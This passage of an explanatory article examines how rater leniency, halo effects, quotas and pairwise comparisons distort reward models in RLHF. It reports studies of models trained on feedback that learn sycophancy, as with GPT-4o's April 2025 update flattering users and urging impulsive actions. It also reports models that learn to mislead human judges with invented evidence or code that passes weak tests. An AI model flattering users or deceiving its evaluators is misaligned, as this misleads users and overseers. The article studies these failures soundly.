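where p is the chance that people prefer the winning answer. A larger gap raises p and shrinks the first factor, but it also raises the second. If p follows the Bradley-Terry model, the error is zero for tied answers, rises until the gap reaches about 1.3, and only then falls. The theory therefore doesn't explain why the closest pairs should be the most harmful.

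The results are also compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because a reward model can need pairs of excellent answers, which are often close, and still learn little from one unreliable label for each pair. Lin and colleagues estimate that measuring p to within 10 percentage points would take between 28 and 97 judgements per pair when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the confidence required. They consider this too expensive for a whole dataset, but a developer could still collect repeated judgements for a small number of excellent answers.

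This study used comparisons and gaps estimated by a reward model, so it didn't test what happens when raters compress their scores. It supports the narrower point that pairs that people find hard to tell apart may add more noise than information.

### How directly have experiments tested this?

No published experiment appears to have given raters different offsets, trained a reward model on their scores and measured the effect on the policy, so the derivation for leniency that differs between answers seems not to have been tested directly. Raj added corrupted raters to the data but measured only how well the method predicted scores, and did not train a policy on the result.

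The closest test is older and concerns translation. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, trained translation models from German and Chinese into English. They replaced human ratings with an automatic measure of translation quality between 0 and 1, which they then distorted. For harsh or lenient raters they used

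distorted score = score^ρ

where ρ is above 1 for a harsh rater and below 1 for a lenient one. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.74 when ρ is 0.25, and 0.008 when ρ is 4.

The models improved at least 90% as much under most degrees of harshness or leniency as they did with undistorted scores. The most extreme harshness reduced the improvement by up to 35%, while leniency reduced it by at most about 7%. Coarse scales with at least six levels did no measurable harm. Random variation as large as that among real raters reduced the improvement by about 30%.

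The difference between harsh and lenient scores is roughly what the slope would predict. The Chinese translations initially averaged about 0.33. Near that score, the most extreme harshness shrinks small differences to about a seventh of their size, while the most extreme leniency shrinks them to a little over half. Few translations were good enough to score near the top of the scale, so leniency could not cause much of a ceiling effect. With today's models and a seven-point scale, lenient raters might do more harm than harsh ones.

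This experiment supports the claim that shared leniency does little damage, but it didn't test what happens when raters differ, because every translation received the same distortion. The models also learned directly from the scores, without a reward model.

### Where shared leniency still matters

Leniency no longer cancels out when a developer compares scores with a fixed number. Suppose a company trains its policy further only on answers that score at least 6 out of 7. Of the four answers in the example, the strict rater would accept none, the accurate rater would accept D, and the lenient rater would accept B, C and D. With the lenient rater's scores, the policy would learn to imitate all three answers, which have an average quality of 5, instead of D alone, which has a quality of 6.

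An offset in scores between prompts can also become a problem when the developer applies a cut-off. If raters are generous about poems and harsh about tax advice, the same threshold lets through mediocre poems and rejects good tax advice. This changes the mix of topics the developer keeps and sets a different standard for each.

The same applies when the reward is a pass or a fail. *OSReward* (2026) reports on 27 AI judges that assessed whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. Their main error was "false success", or passing an attempt that had failed, which the researchers describe as a form of leniency. Such leniency changes the policy even if the judge is equally lenient about every attempt. A failed attempt that passes gets the same reward as a real success, so training does not favor the success.

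Release decisions can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a company releases a new version only if its answers average at least 5.5. A version that would have scored 5.3 last year will pass if the raters have since become 0.3 points more generous. The company could guard against this by having the same raters score the old and new versions together and looking at the difference. But if both versions get mostly 7s, the difference will be close to zero even when the new version is much better.

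## What does halo do to a reward model?

Halo can make a reward model rank a worse answer above a better one, even when the same person judged both. Equal leniency toward every answer to a prompt cancels out, but halo raises some answers more than others. If polished writing makes an answer seem more accurate to raters, the reward model learns to reward polish as though it were accuracy.

### How one quality pulls on another

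A simple way to model halo is to assume that the quality a rater notices most pulls the other scores towards it. If that quality is style, then

accuracy score = (1 − h) × true accuracy + h × style

where h is the strength of the pull. A rater with an h of 0 has no halo, and one with an h of 1 scores accuracy purely on style. The table shows two answers on a scale of 1 to 5 with an invented pull of one half.

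| Answer | True accuracy | Style | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Plain | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The plain answer is two points more accurate, but the rater scores it half a point lower. For these two answers, the order reverses whenever h is above 0.4.

Asking the rater to compare the answers directly wouldn't help, because the polished one would still seem more accurate. If the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the polished answer wins 62% of the time, compared with 12% without halo. Adding more raters wouldn't help either if style sways all of them.

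Halo also changes how much each quality counts toward the reward. Suppose a developer wants accuracy to make up 80% of the reward and style 20%. Half of the rater's accuracy score reflects style, so accuracy actually counts for only 40% of the reward and style for 60%. The plain answer would win by 3.6 to 2.6 on true quality, but the polished answer wins by 3.8 to 2.8 with the rater's scores.

### Why separate scores tell a developer less than they seem to

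Developers often collect separate scores for qualities such as correctness and coherence so that they can control each one, but halo undermines this. For example, if accuracy and style are unrelated and vary equally, and halo pulls each accuracy score halfway toward the style score, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.71. Half of the variance in the accuracy scores will then come from style.

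A developer who knew h could subtract the effect of style from the accuracy score. For the polished answer, (3.5 − 0.5 × 5) / 0.5 gives the true accuracy of 2. But dividing by one half doubles any random error in the accuracy score, and h is hard to estimate because some of the correlation between scores may be real.

The problem can be worse with AI judges. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 scored texts for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance in a single reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for people's scores, so its second score added almost no information to the first. The earlier scores in a reply are part of the model's input when it generates the later ones, so the first can influence the rest.

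Separate scores may still reduce some biases. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared two datasets labelled by GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 chose the better answer, and 43% of the preferred answers contained bold text, against 17% of the others. In the other, GPT-4 scored four qualities separately, the dataset's creators averaged the scores, and the shares were 3.2% and 2.6%. However, in both datasets, preferred answers were about a quarter more likely to contain a list. The answers also came from different models, so this is weak evidence that separate scoring caused the difference.

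### Assertive answers and the errors people miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment on how tone affects judgements of accuracy. Hidden instructions made language models answer cautiously or assertively, and online workers marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves.

The workers found factual errors in fewer answers than the researchers did. The gap was 5.3 percentage points for cautious answers, 16.2 for answers written without special instructions and 22.3 for assertive ones. The researchers found errors less often in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The workers reported errors more often in the cautious answers, the same kind of reversal as in the example above. However,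 the researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

An earlier part of the study came closer to isolating halo. The researchers showed workers some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Being irrelevant didn't make these answers less accurate, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked them as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. They didn't mark them down for repetition or formatting, so the bad impression affected only some of the scores.

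Hosking and colleagues also asked a separate group to score answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered these scores the most, while factual errors lowered them much less. A policy trained on such scores would gain relatively little from getting its facts right. But the estimate for factual errors relies on the errors that workers marked, and workers miss many, so it may understate how much people mind the errors they notice.

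*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) says people mistake fluency for truthfulness because of halo, and recommends splitting an answer into individual facts for them to check.

More recently, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared 29,347 chatbot answers from PRISM, rated on a 100-point scale, with other answers to the same prompt. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, after allowing for its other features and the model that wrote it. Of the 12 features they measured, length had the strongest association with the rating.

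People also perceived longer answers as more factual and answers with lists as more helpful. These associations were weak, and longer answers may contain more facts. But the density of numbers and capitalised words, a rough measure of how specific an answer is, was almost unrelated to how factual people thought the answer was.

### How reward models enlarge a leaning

A reward model can favour a surface feature more strongly than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this by rewriting answers to create pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

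On average, the features correlated +0.36 with trained reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Across the features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time, while random choices would disagree about half the time. The models did worst on jargon and vagueness, disagreeing with people on more than half of the pairs. They did best on lists, which people also liked.

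The opposite signs mean that the reward models were not simply exaggerating what people liked in these pairs. They may instead have learned from their training data to favor jargon. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Those answers may also have shown more expertise, and a reward model that can't separate jargon from expertise would learn to reward the jargon itself. It can therefore end up with something like halo even if the annotators had none.

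A reward model can also turn a slight preference into a consistent one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 54.4% chance of being preferred corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.18. If the reward model adds 0.18 to every answer with jargon, it will score the version with jargon higher in every pair of otherwise equal answers, although people would be close to indifferent. Counting how often the jargon version scores higher can therefore make a small bias look large. How much the bias affects the policy depends on β, as with the length bonus described earlier.

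A very small amount of data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with lists or bold text from a training set, then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had such formatting. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting.

| Share of biased pairs added | Reward model chose the list | Reward model chose the bold text |
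|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The largest share in the table is at most about 500 pairs. The experiment probably overstates how easily ordinary halo would have this effect, because the added pairs all favored the same kind of answer and nothing else in the data contradicted them. In natural data, some well-formatted answers lose because they are wrong.

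Policies trained with a biased reward model also used more lists and bold text, especially when the reward model kept scoring fresh answers during training. After 20,000 prompts, a policy trained over several rounds of fresh answers was already about as biased as one trained on 60,000 prompts in a single round, and further rounds made it more biased. Zhang and colleagues point out that a policy can usually change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

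Better reward models still have such biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested an older reward model and four at or near the state of the art, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the public test described earlier. Starting the correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. This resembles the workers' trust in assertive answers, but the study doesn't trace the bias to human ratings.

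Attempts to remove a bias can overcorrect. The older model favoured long answers to school maths problems. Several of the newer models were trained on data chosen to eliminate a preference for long answers, and they penalised length so much that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

### How sycophancy differs from halo

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as a model's tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when this conflicts with facts or sound judgement. This differs from halo, which is an error in how a person rates an answer. Sycophancy also depends on what the user believes. "Yes, you can see the Great Wall from the Moon" is sycophantic if the user has just said so, but only a mistake if the user asked a neutral question.

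Halo can encourage sycophancy if raters who enjoy agreement also judge agreeing answers to be more accurate. Sycophancy can also arise without halo, because raters may share the user's false belief or prefer an answer they know is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues show when training makes sycophancy more common. For a prompt that expresses a false belief, let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with it. In the notation used earlier,

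change in that share = p × (1 − p) × (A − C) / Z

where A is the average of exp(reward / β) among answers that agree, C is the same average among answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy rises if A is larger than C. If the starting policy almost never agrees with the false belief, p is close to zero and training has little to amplify.

Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose half of the starting policy's answers agree with the user and half correct the mistake. Every correction has a reward of 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0, but the other tenth are charming enough to get a 3. Corrections have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.3. With a β of 2, training lowers the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 45%. With a β of 0.5, it raises the share to 85%. The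 same formula applies to polish, jargon or any other feature, so a bias that seems harmless in light training (high β) can dominate in heavier training (low β).

Fein and colleagues measured this kind of bias with questions that each reward model could answer correctly when the user expressed no opinion. They then added the user's answer to each prompt and checked how often the reward model favored that answer.

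| Reward model | Sided with a wrong user | Sided with a correct user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | almost 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

An ideal reward model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal representation of an answer reduced the bias against hedging. The same method did not work for sycophancy, because it either made the reward models less likely to side with users who were right or had other drawbacks.

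### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it described several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of the model's memory of past chats, and fresher data. Each change had seemed beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the clicks had probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour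 agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results that separate the clicks' effect from the other changes'.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. That user test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model, so it could easily share the same bias. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. It later said this was the wrong decision, and that it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the numbers looked good.

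This episode is better evidence of sycophancy than of halo. A thumbs-up is a single rating of the whole answer, so we can't tell from it whether users who enjoyed the flattery also thought the answers were more accurate.

### When approval rises but correctness doesn't

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one based on general preferences between chatbots and one based on judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, which imitated how people check code.

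People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether the model had produced the output before or after training.

| Task | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
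| Questions, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the specialised reward model, people's judgements were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than chance. The question-answering model had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could be wrong but still pass the tests people thought of.

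Later work casts doubt on how far this applies to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it truncated the passages before passing them to the policy. GPT-4o estimated that about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. In the halo formula, this is like setting h to 1, because a reward model that can't check accuracy can only reward how convincing an argument sounds.

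Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings with the full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the incomplete passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. They did not repeat the human study, so it is unclear whether people would still have approved more of the wrong answers. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that setting.

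Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that withholding the passage imitates people who don't have time to read it. The second point is reasonable for work that annotators can't check, but it makes the result a warning about such work, not about human feedback in general. The critics accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

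A rising reward doesn't show that a policy is improving. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted half of the preferences used to train a reward model, then used the model to choose the best of several answers. The chosen answers were no better than randomly selected ones, but their rewards kept rising. This is expected if corrupting a preference means reversing it, since reversing half of the preferences at random leaves no information about which answer is better. The highest reward in a group of answers also tends to rise as the group grows, whatever the reward measures. To find out whether the answers have improved, a developer has to check them against something other than the reward model or the people whose judgements trained it.

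## Do comparisons and forced distributions remove the inflation?

Comparing two answers removes a rater's leniency if the same person judges both. A comparison also has no top score, so it can show which of two excellent answers is better. A forced distribution stops the average from rising, but it does so by fixing the number of high grades in advance, whether or not the work deserves them. Both methods leave the rater's personal taste in the data and discard information about how good the work is in absolute terms.

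### Quotas, rankings and forced choice at work

Under a forced distribution, supervisors may give each grade to only a set share of their staff, such as 20% for the top grade, 70% for the middle and 10% for the bottom. Some companies also dismiss the lowest group every year, a practice known as "rank and yank".

The US Army caps only the top grade, which senior officers can give to fewer than half of the subordinates they rate. Evans and Bae (2018) examined how far a forced distribution fails to identify the highest performers in *Simulation-based analysis of a forced distribution performance appraisal system*.

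Forced distributions fail partly because small groups differ by chance. Suppose that 20% of a large workforce deserves the top grade, and each supervisor has five randomly assigned employees and must give the grade to exactly one. Then 33% of the groups contain nobody who deserves it, and 26% contain more than one person who does. Even if every supervisor judges perfectly, a third of the top grades go to people who don't deserve them. If each group instead has 50 employees and ten top grades, the share falls to 11%.

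In a 2005 study described in a Newswise press release, Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith simulated the effect of annual dismissals on companies over 30 years. They varied the share of staff dismissed, the reliability of the ratings, the quality of hiring and the number of people who left by choice. The workforce's average potential rose in every scenario, by as much as 48% when companies dismissed many people using reliable ratings. The improvement was about 16% a year for the first two years, 2% in year six, 1% in year ten and zero after year 20. The gains presumably shrank because each round of dismissals left fewer weak employees to replace.

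This simulation models replacing staff and takes the reliability of the ratings as given, so it can't show whether a quota makes ratings more accurate. It also didn't measure effects on morale or the company's overall performance. Another simulation, *A new hope for rank and yank*, suggests a probationary period before dismissal could preserve some of the gains and might seem fairer to employees.

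Raters tend to dislike quotas. Schleicher, Bull and Green reported in 2009 that people found a forced distribution harder to use and less fair than ordinary ratings. Employees have also challenged such systems in court. An expert witness in a 1975 age-discrimination case over one of them argues in strategy+business that quotas rest on the false assumption that performance follows a normal curve, and that they require too much of human judgement.

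Supervisors can also rank employees without grading them, either by ordering the whole team from best to worst or by choosing the better person in each pair. The second method, paired comparison, dates from the 1920s and is based on the assumption that people judge two things side by side more reliably than one thing alone. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) cites studies in which paired comparison made teachers' assessments of students' writing more consistent and accurate.

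Workplace studies provide similar evidence. Heneman's 1986 meta-analysis found that supervisors' judgements matched measurable results, such as sales, more closely when they compared employees with one another than when they rated each on an absolute scale. Goffin and colleagues later found support for having raters place each employee on a percentile scale relative to others in the same job. This evidence is more relevant to accuracy than the simulations, although sales figures are an incomplete measure of performance.

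In the 1940s, the US Army tried a forced-choice form instead. The rater read small groups of statements and chose the ones in each group that described the officer best and worst. The statements in a group sounded about equally flattering, but earlier research had shown that only some of them distinguished good officers from weak ones. A rater who wanted to help a friend therefore couldn't tell which choice would raise the score. Officers disliked giving scores they couldn't see, and the Army soon abandoned the form. According to Jawahar and Williams, psychologists introduced such forms specifically to prevent deliberate inflation, but only three studies in their meta-analysis tested whether the forms work.

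Annotators who compare AI answers also have to choose, but they know which answer their choice will help, so pairwise comparison does not stop them from favouring an answer they want to win. This matters less than in the Army, because annotators rarely have a reason to favour one anonymous answer.

### How a comparison cancels leniency

A pairwise comparison without ties is a forced distribution in miniature, since one answer has to win and the other has to lose. Suppose the rater forms an impression of each answer before choosing:

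impression of A = quality of A + b + error in judging A

impression of B = quality of B + b + error in judging B

Here b is the rater's offset, as before. The rater chooses A if its impression is higher, so only the difference matters:

difference = (quality of A − quality of B) + (error in judging A − error in judging B)

The offset has disappeared. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, which has a bell shape much like the normal curve, the Bradley-Terry formula with quality as the reward gives the exact chance of choosing A. The reward model can then learn from strict and lenient raters together without information about which are which. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the model's training objective needs only pairs to rank, not absolute reward labels.

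In the worst case described earlier, the strict rater gave answer D a 5 and the lenient rater gave answer B a 6, although D was two points better. If either rater compares the two answers, D should win about 88% of the time.

Comparisons can also recover differences lost at the top of the scale. The lenient rater gave both C and D a 7 only because that was the highest score allowed. If asked which is better, the same rater should choose D about 73% of the time. From enough such choices, a reward model can learn that D is one point better. In the earlier example, the best policy would then write D 64% of the time, as it did with accurate scores, instead of 40%.

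This works only if the rater can tell apart answers that would get the same top score on the form. Someone who can't see any difference between two excellent answers will choose at random. Similarly, a rater who uses a narrow range, reporting only 5s and 6s, will still make good comparisons if they see large differences. But if differences in quality affect the rater's impressions only half as much as before, and the errors stay as large, D beats C only 62% of the time and the reward model learns half the gap.

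Comparison also does not remove disagreements about what makes a good answer, or biases that favour one answer over the other, such as a halo effect from polished writing. At the British manufacturer, supervisors' differing opinions of particular managers explained more of the variance in scores than their general leniency did. If annotators are like these supervisors, comparison removes the smaller source of variance, general leniency.

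### Ratings and comparisons of the same work

In the most carefully matched test, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories. The experts scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared pairs of paintings on the same qualities.

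The experts agreed more when comparing than when rating. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. These values imply average correlations between two experts of roughly 0.74 and 0.62. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Each expert made about 3,000 comparisons but only 250 ratings, so comparing took much more work, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of judgements.

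Having annotators compare text answers instead of scoring them doesn't seem to have improved agreement much. When annotators compared the answers in Nvidia's HelpSteer2, their choices had a weighted kappa of 0.49 before filtering, against 0.47 for their first helpfulness scores. The scales differ, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

Comparisons separated some answers that had received equal scores. Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Across all pairs, the preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores, so the comparisons and scores mostly gave the same information. The correlation might have been lower if different people had made the comparisons, because these annotators scored both answers just before choosing and may have wanted their choices to match their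 scores.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of judgement and tested them on RewardBench. The right-hand column gives the results for a model trained first on the helpfulness scores and then on comparisons.

| Training data | Trained on this alone | Trained on scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 | – |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Comparisons, with a larger required gap for strong preferences | 91.5 | 93.0 |
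| Comparisons, with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Scores did at least as well as comparisons, and using both gave the best result. But the differences are small, and the researchers used RewardBench to choose among several versions of each model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results for the policies trained on them. A lead of a point or less on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that one kind of data produces better policies.

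The difference was clearer when Wang and colleagues trained policies directly on pairs, without a separate reward model, using either the annotators' choices or pairs constructed from the helpfulness scores.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Pairs constructed from scores | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| Annotators' own comparisons | 40.4 | 52.8 |

Both tests use GPT-4 as a judge, and higher scores are better. The annotators' comparisons were the better training data, but on Arena Hard even the policy trained on them did worse than the starting policy. The result suggests that a developer who wants comparisons should collect them directly instead of deriving them by subtracting one score from another.

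An earlier experiment found much less agreement between scores and comparisons. For *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 and comparisons for answers by Alpaca-7B, a small early model. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and people often gave a 7. The scores and comparisons agreed on only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

In most of the mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. This happened in 45% of pairs, while the scores and the comparison favoured different answers in only 14%. The two answers got equal scores in 40.8% of all pairs, and the comparison produced a winner in about two thirds of those.

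Even so, 40.6% is not much higher than the 33% expected by chance, given how often each verdict occurred. Some of the disagreement may not come from the format, because people often disagreed with each other when using the same one. Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to explain some of their judgements. In one example, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored them separately penalised the denser answer for not following the instructions.

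The evaluation format also affected which training method seemed to work best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, training on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and training on scores raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were about 4 and 5 points. People may value different qualities when they compare than when they score, or the scores may have been too coarse to show the difference.

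The dataset described in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) could be used for a larger test with human judgements. It has 18,750 scores and 12,500 comparisons of answers to open-ended prompts, with 25 scores for each rated answer.

### What returns when raters say how much better

A comparison with two options records only which answer won. Many developers also ask how much better it was, and raters differ as much in how they use that scale as in how they use ordinary scores. In *WorldJen* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), seven people judged whether one AI-generated video was "slightly", "clearly" or "much" better than another. The share of "much better" judgments ranged from 5.2% to 62.6% across the seven.

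Some of the seven saw only a fraction of the videos, but three judged all 750 pairs. The last column shows the average weight of their votes, counting "slightly" as 1, "clearly" as 2 and "much" as 3.

| Annotator | Slightly better | Clearly better | Much better | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A co-author of the study | 17.6% | 25.9% | 56.5% | 2.39 |
| Annotator with a background in social sciences | 40.9% | 21.6% | 37.5% | 1.97 |
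| Annotator with a background in mathematics | 33.6% | 61.2% | 5.2% | 1.72 |

Inbasekar and colleagues used only the direction of each vote in their Bradley-Terry ranking, so these differences had no effect on it. A reward model that weighted votes by strength would count the co-author's choices 39% more heavily than the mathematician's because the co-author used stronger words. This would give some people's tastes more influence, but it wouldn't make the reward model favour higher scores in general, as leniency might.

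Strength labels contain information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer in 73.9% of the cases they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". With only 75 repeated judgements, this difference could be chance. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports further evidence from HelpSteer3, where stronger labels from some annotators predicted whether another annotator would agree.

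However, this check doesn't show that the steps on the scale are equal. A loss that requires a reward gap of 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better" assumes that the first preference is three times as strong. When Wang and colleagues trained on comparisons alone, that loss did no better than ignoring strength, but giving more weight to strong preferences raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7.

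*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares preference-strength labels only when they come from the same annotator. If an annotator calls one preference clear and another slight, the method trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the scores of the two responses in the first case, without specifying how much larger.

They tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, with four judgements per pair. Using annotators' stated strength of preference raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Measuring strength by agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's final result with about 30% fewer pairs. Response times were not useful, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions.

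This may help explain why preference strength was more useful to Wang and colleagues. They averaged three annotators' preferences, so a response counted as "much better" only if the annotators broadly agreed. Their strength labels therefore partly measured agreement. Developers who already pay several people to judge each pair may gain more from counting votes than from asking each person how strong their preference is.

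### When one group is better than another

Critics of forced distributions often point out that a quota punishes good people in an excellent team and rewards poor performers in a weak one. Comparison within a team has the same problem, because it can't show that the worst person in one team is better than the best in another.

This objection is much weaker when training a policy. Here, a group of answers to the same prompt corresponds to a team, and a bonus shared by every answer in the group cancels out, as shown earlier. The policy has to answer every prompt, so it never chooses between a poem for one user and tax advice for another. Even if all the poems are excellent and all the tax advice is poor, the developer wants the policy to write the best available answer to each prompt.

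The objection applies again when a developer selects data across prompts. Suppose the answers to an easy prompt have qualities of 5 and 6, and the answers to a hard prompt have qualities of 2 and 3. In both pairs, the better answer wins about 73% of the time. Rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for both pairs therefore fit the comparisons as well as the actual qualities do. A developer who uses those rewards and keeps only answers with positive ones will keep the hard prompt's answer of quality 3 and discard the easy prompt's answer of quality 5.

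Rewards from models trained on comparisons are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues' best reward model gave RewardBench answers rewards ranging from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer with a reward of −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one. Such models can still pick the best of ten answers to a single prompt. For filtering by a fixed threshold, Wang and colleagues recommend models trained on scores, because a predicted 4 means "perfectly helpful" on the annotators' scale. However, those predictions carry over any leniency in the original scores.

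Safety decisions also need an absolute standard. If two answers explain how to make a dangerous substance and one leaves out a step, the less dangerous answer wins the comparison. A company that trains its model to imitate winning answers would then teach it to give dangerous instructions. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct, although a model can still learn from a pair in which both answers are wrong.

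Nvidia's guidelines let annotators declare that neither answer was valid, for example when both stated the wrong time in Singapore. This option adds a minimum standard to the comparison, but the researchers excluded the resulting judgements, so the reward model didn't learn from them that both answers were bad.

Comparing answers to different prompts could put them on a common scale. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), reward models trained on such comparisons did better than those trained on comparisons within a prompt, particularly when the answers to each prompt were very similar. However, the preference labels came from another reward model instead of human annotators. People might judge poems more leniently than tax advice, and comparisons between prompts would bring that leniency back.

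Zhao and colleagues used comparisons to order the paintings, and anchored the scale from 1 to 5 with paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. The anchors reduced the average difference between two methods of converting comparisons into scores from 0.28 points to 0.16. A developer could do the same with a small set of carefully scored answers, but the whole scale would be too high if the people who scored those answers were all lenient.

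### Relative rewards without human raters

Developers apply a similar rule to rewards from reward models, AI judges and automatic tests. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the policy writes several answers to each prompt. The algorithm then converts each reward into an advantage, which determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely:

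advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Subtracting the average score removes any constant offset, so adding two points to every answer has no effect. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in spread, so it doesn't matter if the judge uses only a narrow part of the scale.

| Rewards for four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (strict rater) | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
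| 5, 6, 7, 7 (lenient rater) | −1.51, −0.30, 0.90, 0.90 |
| 1, 1, 1, 7 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| 6.9, 6.9, 6.9, 7.0 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

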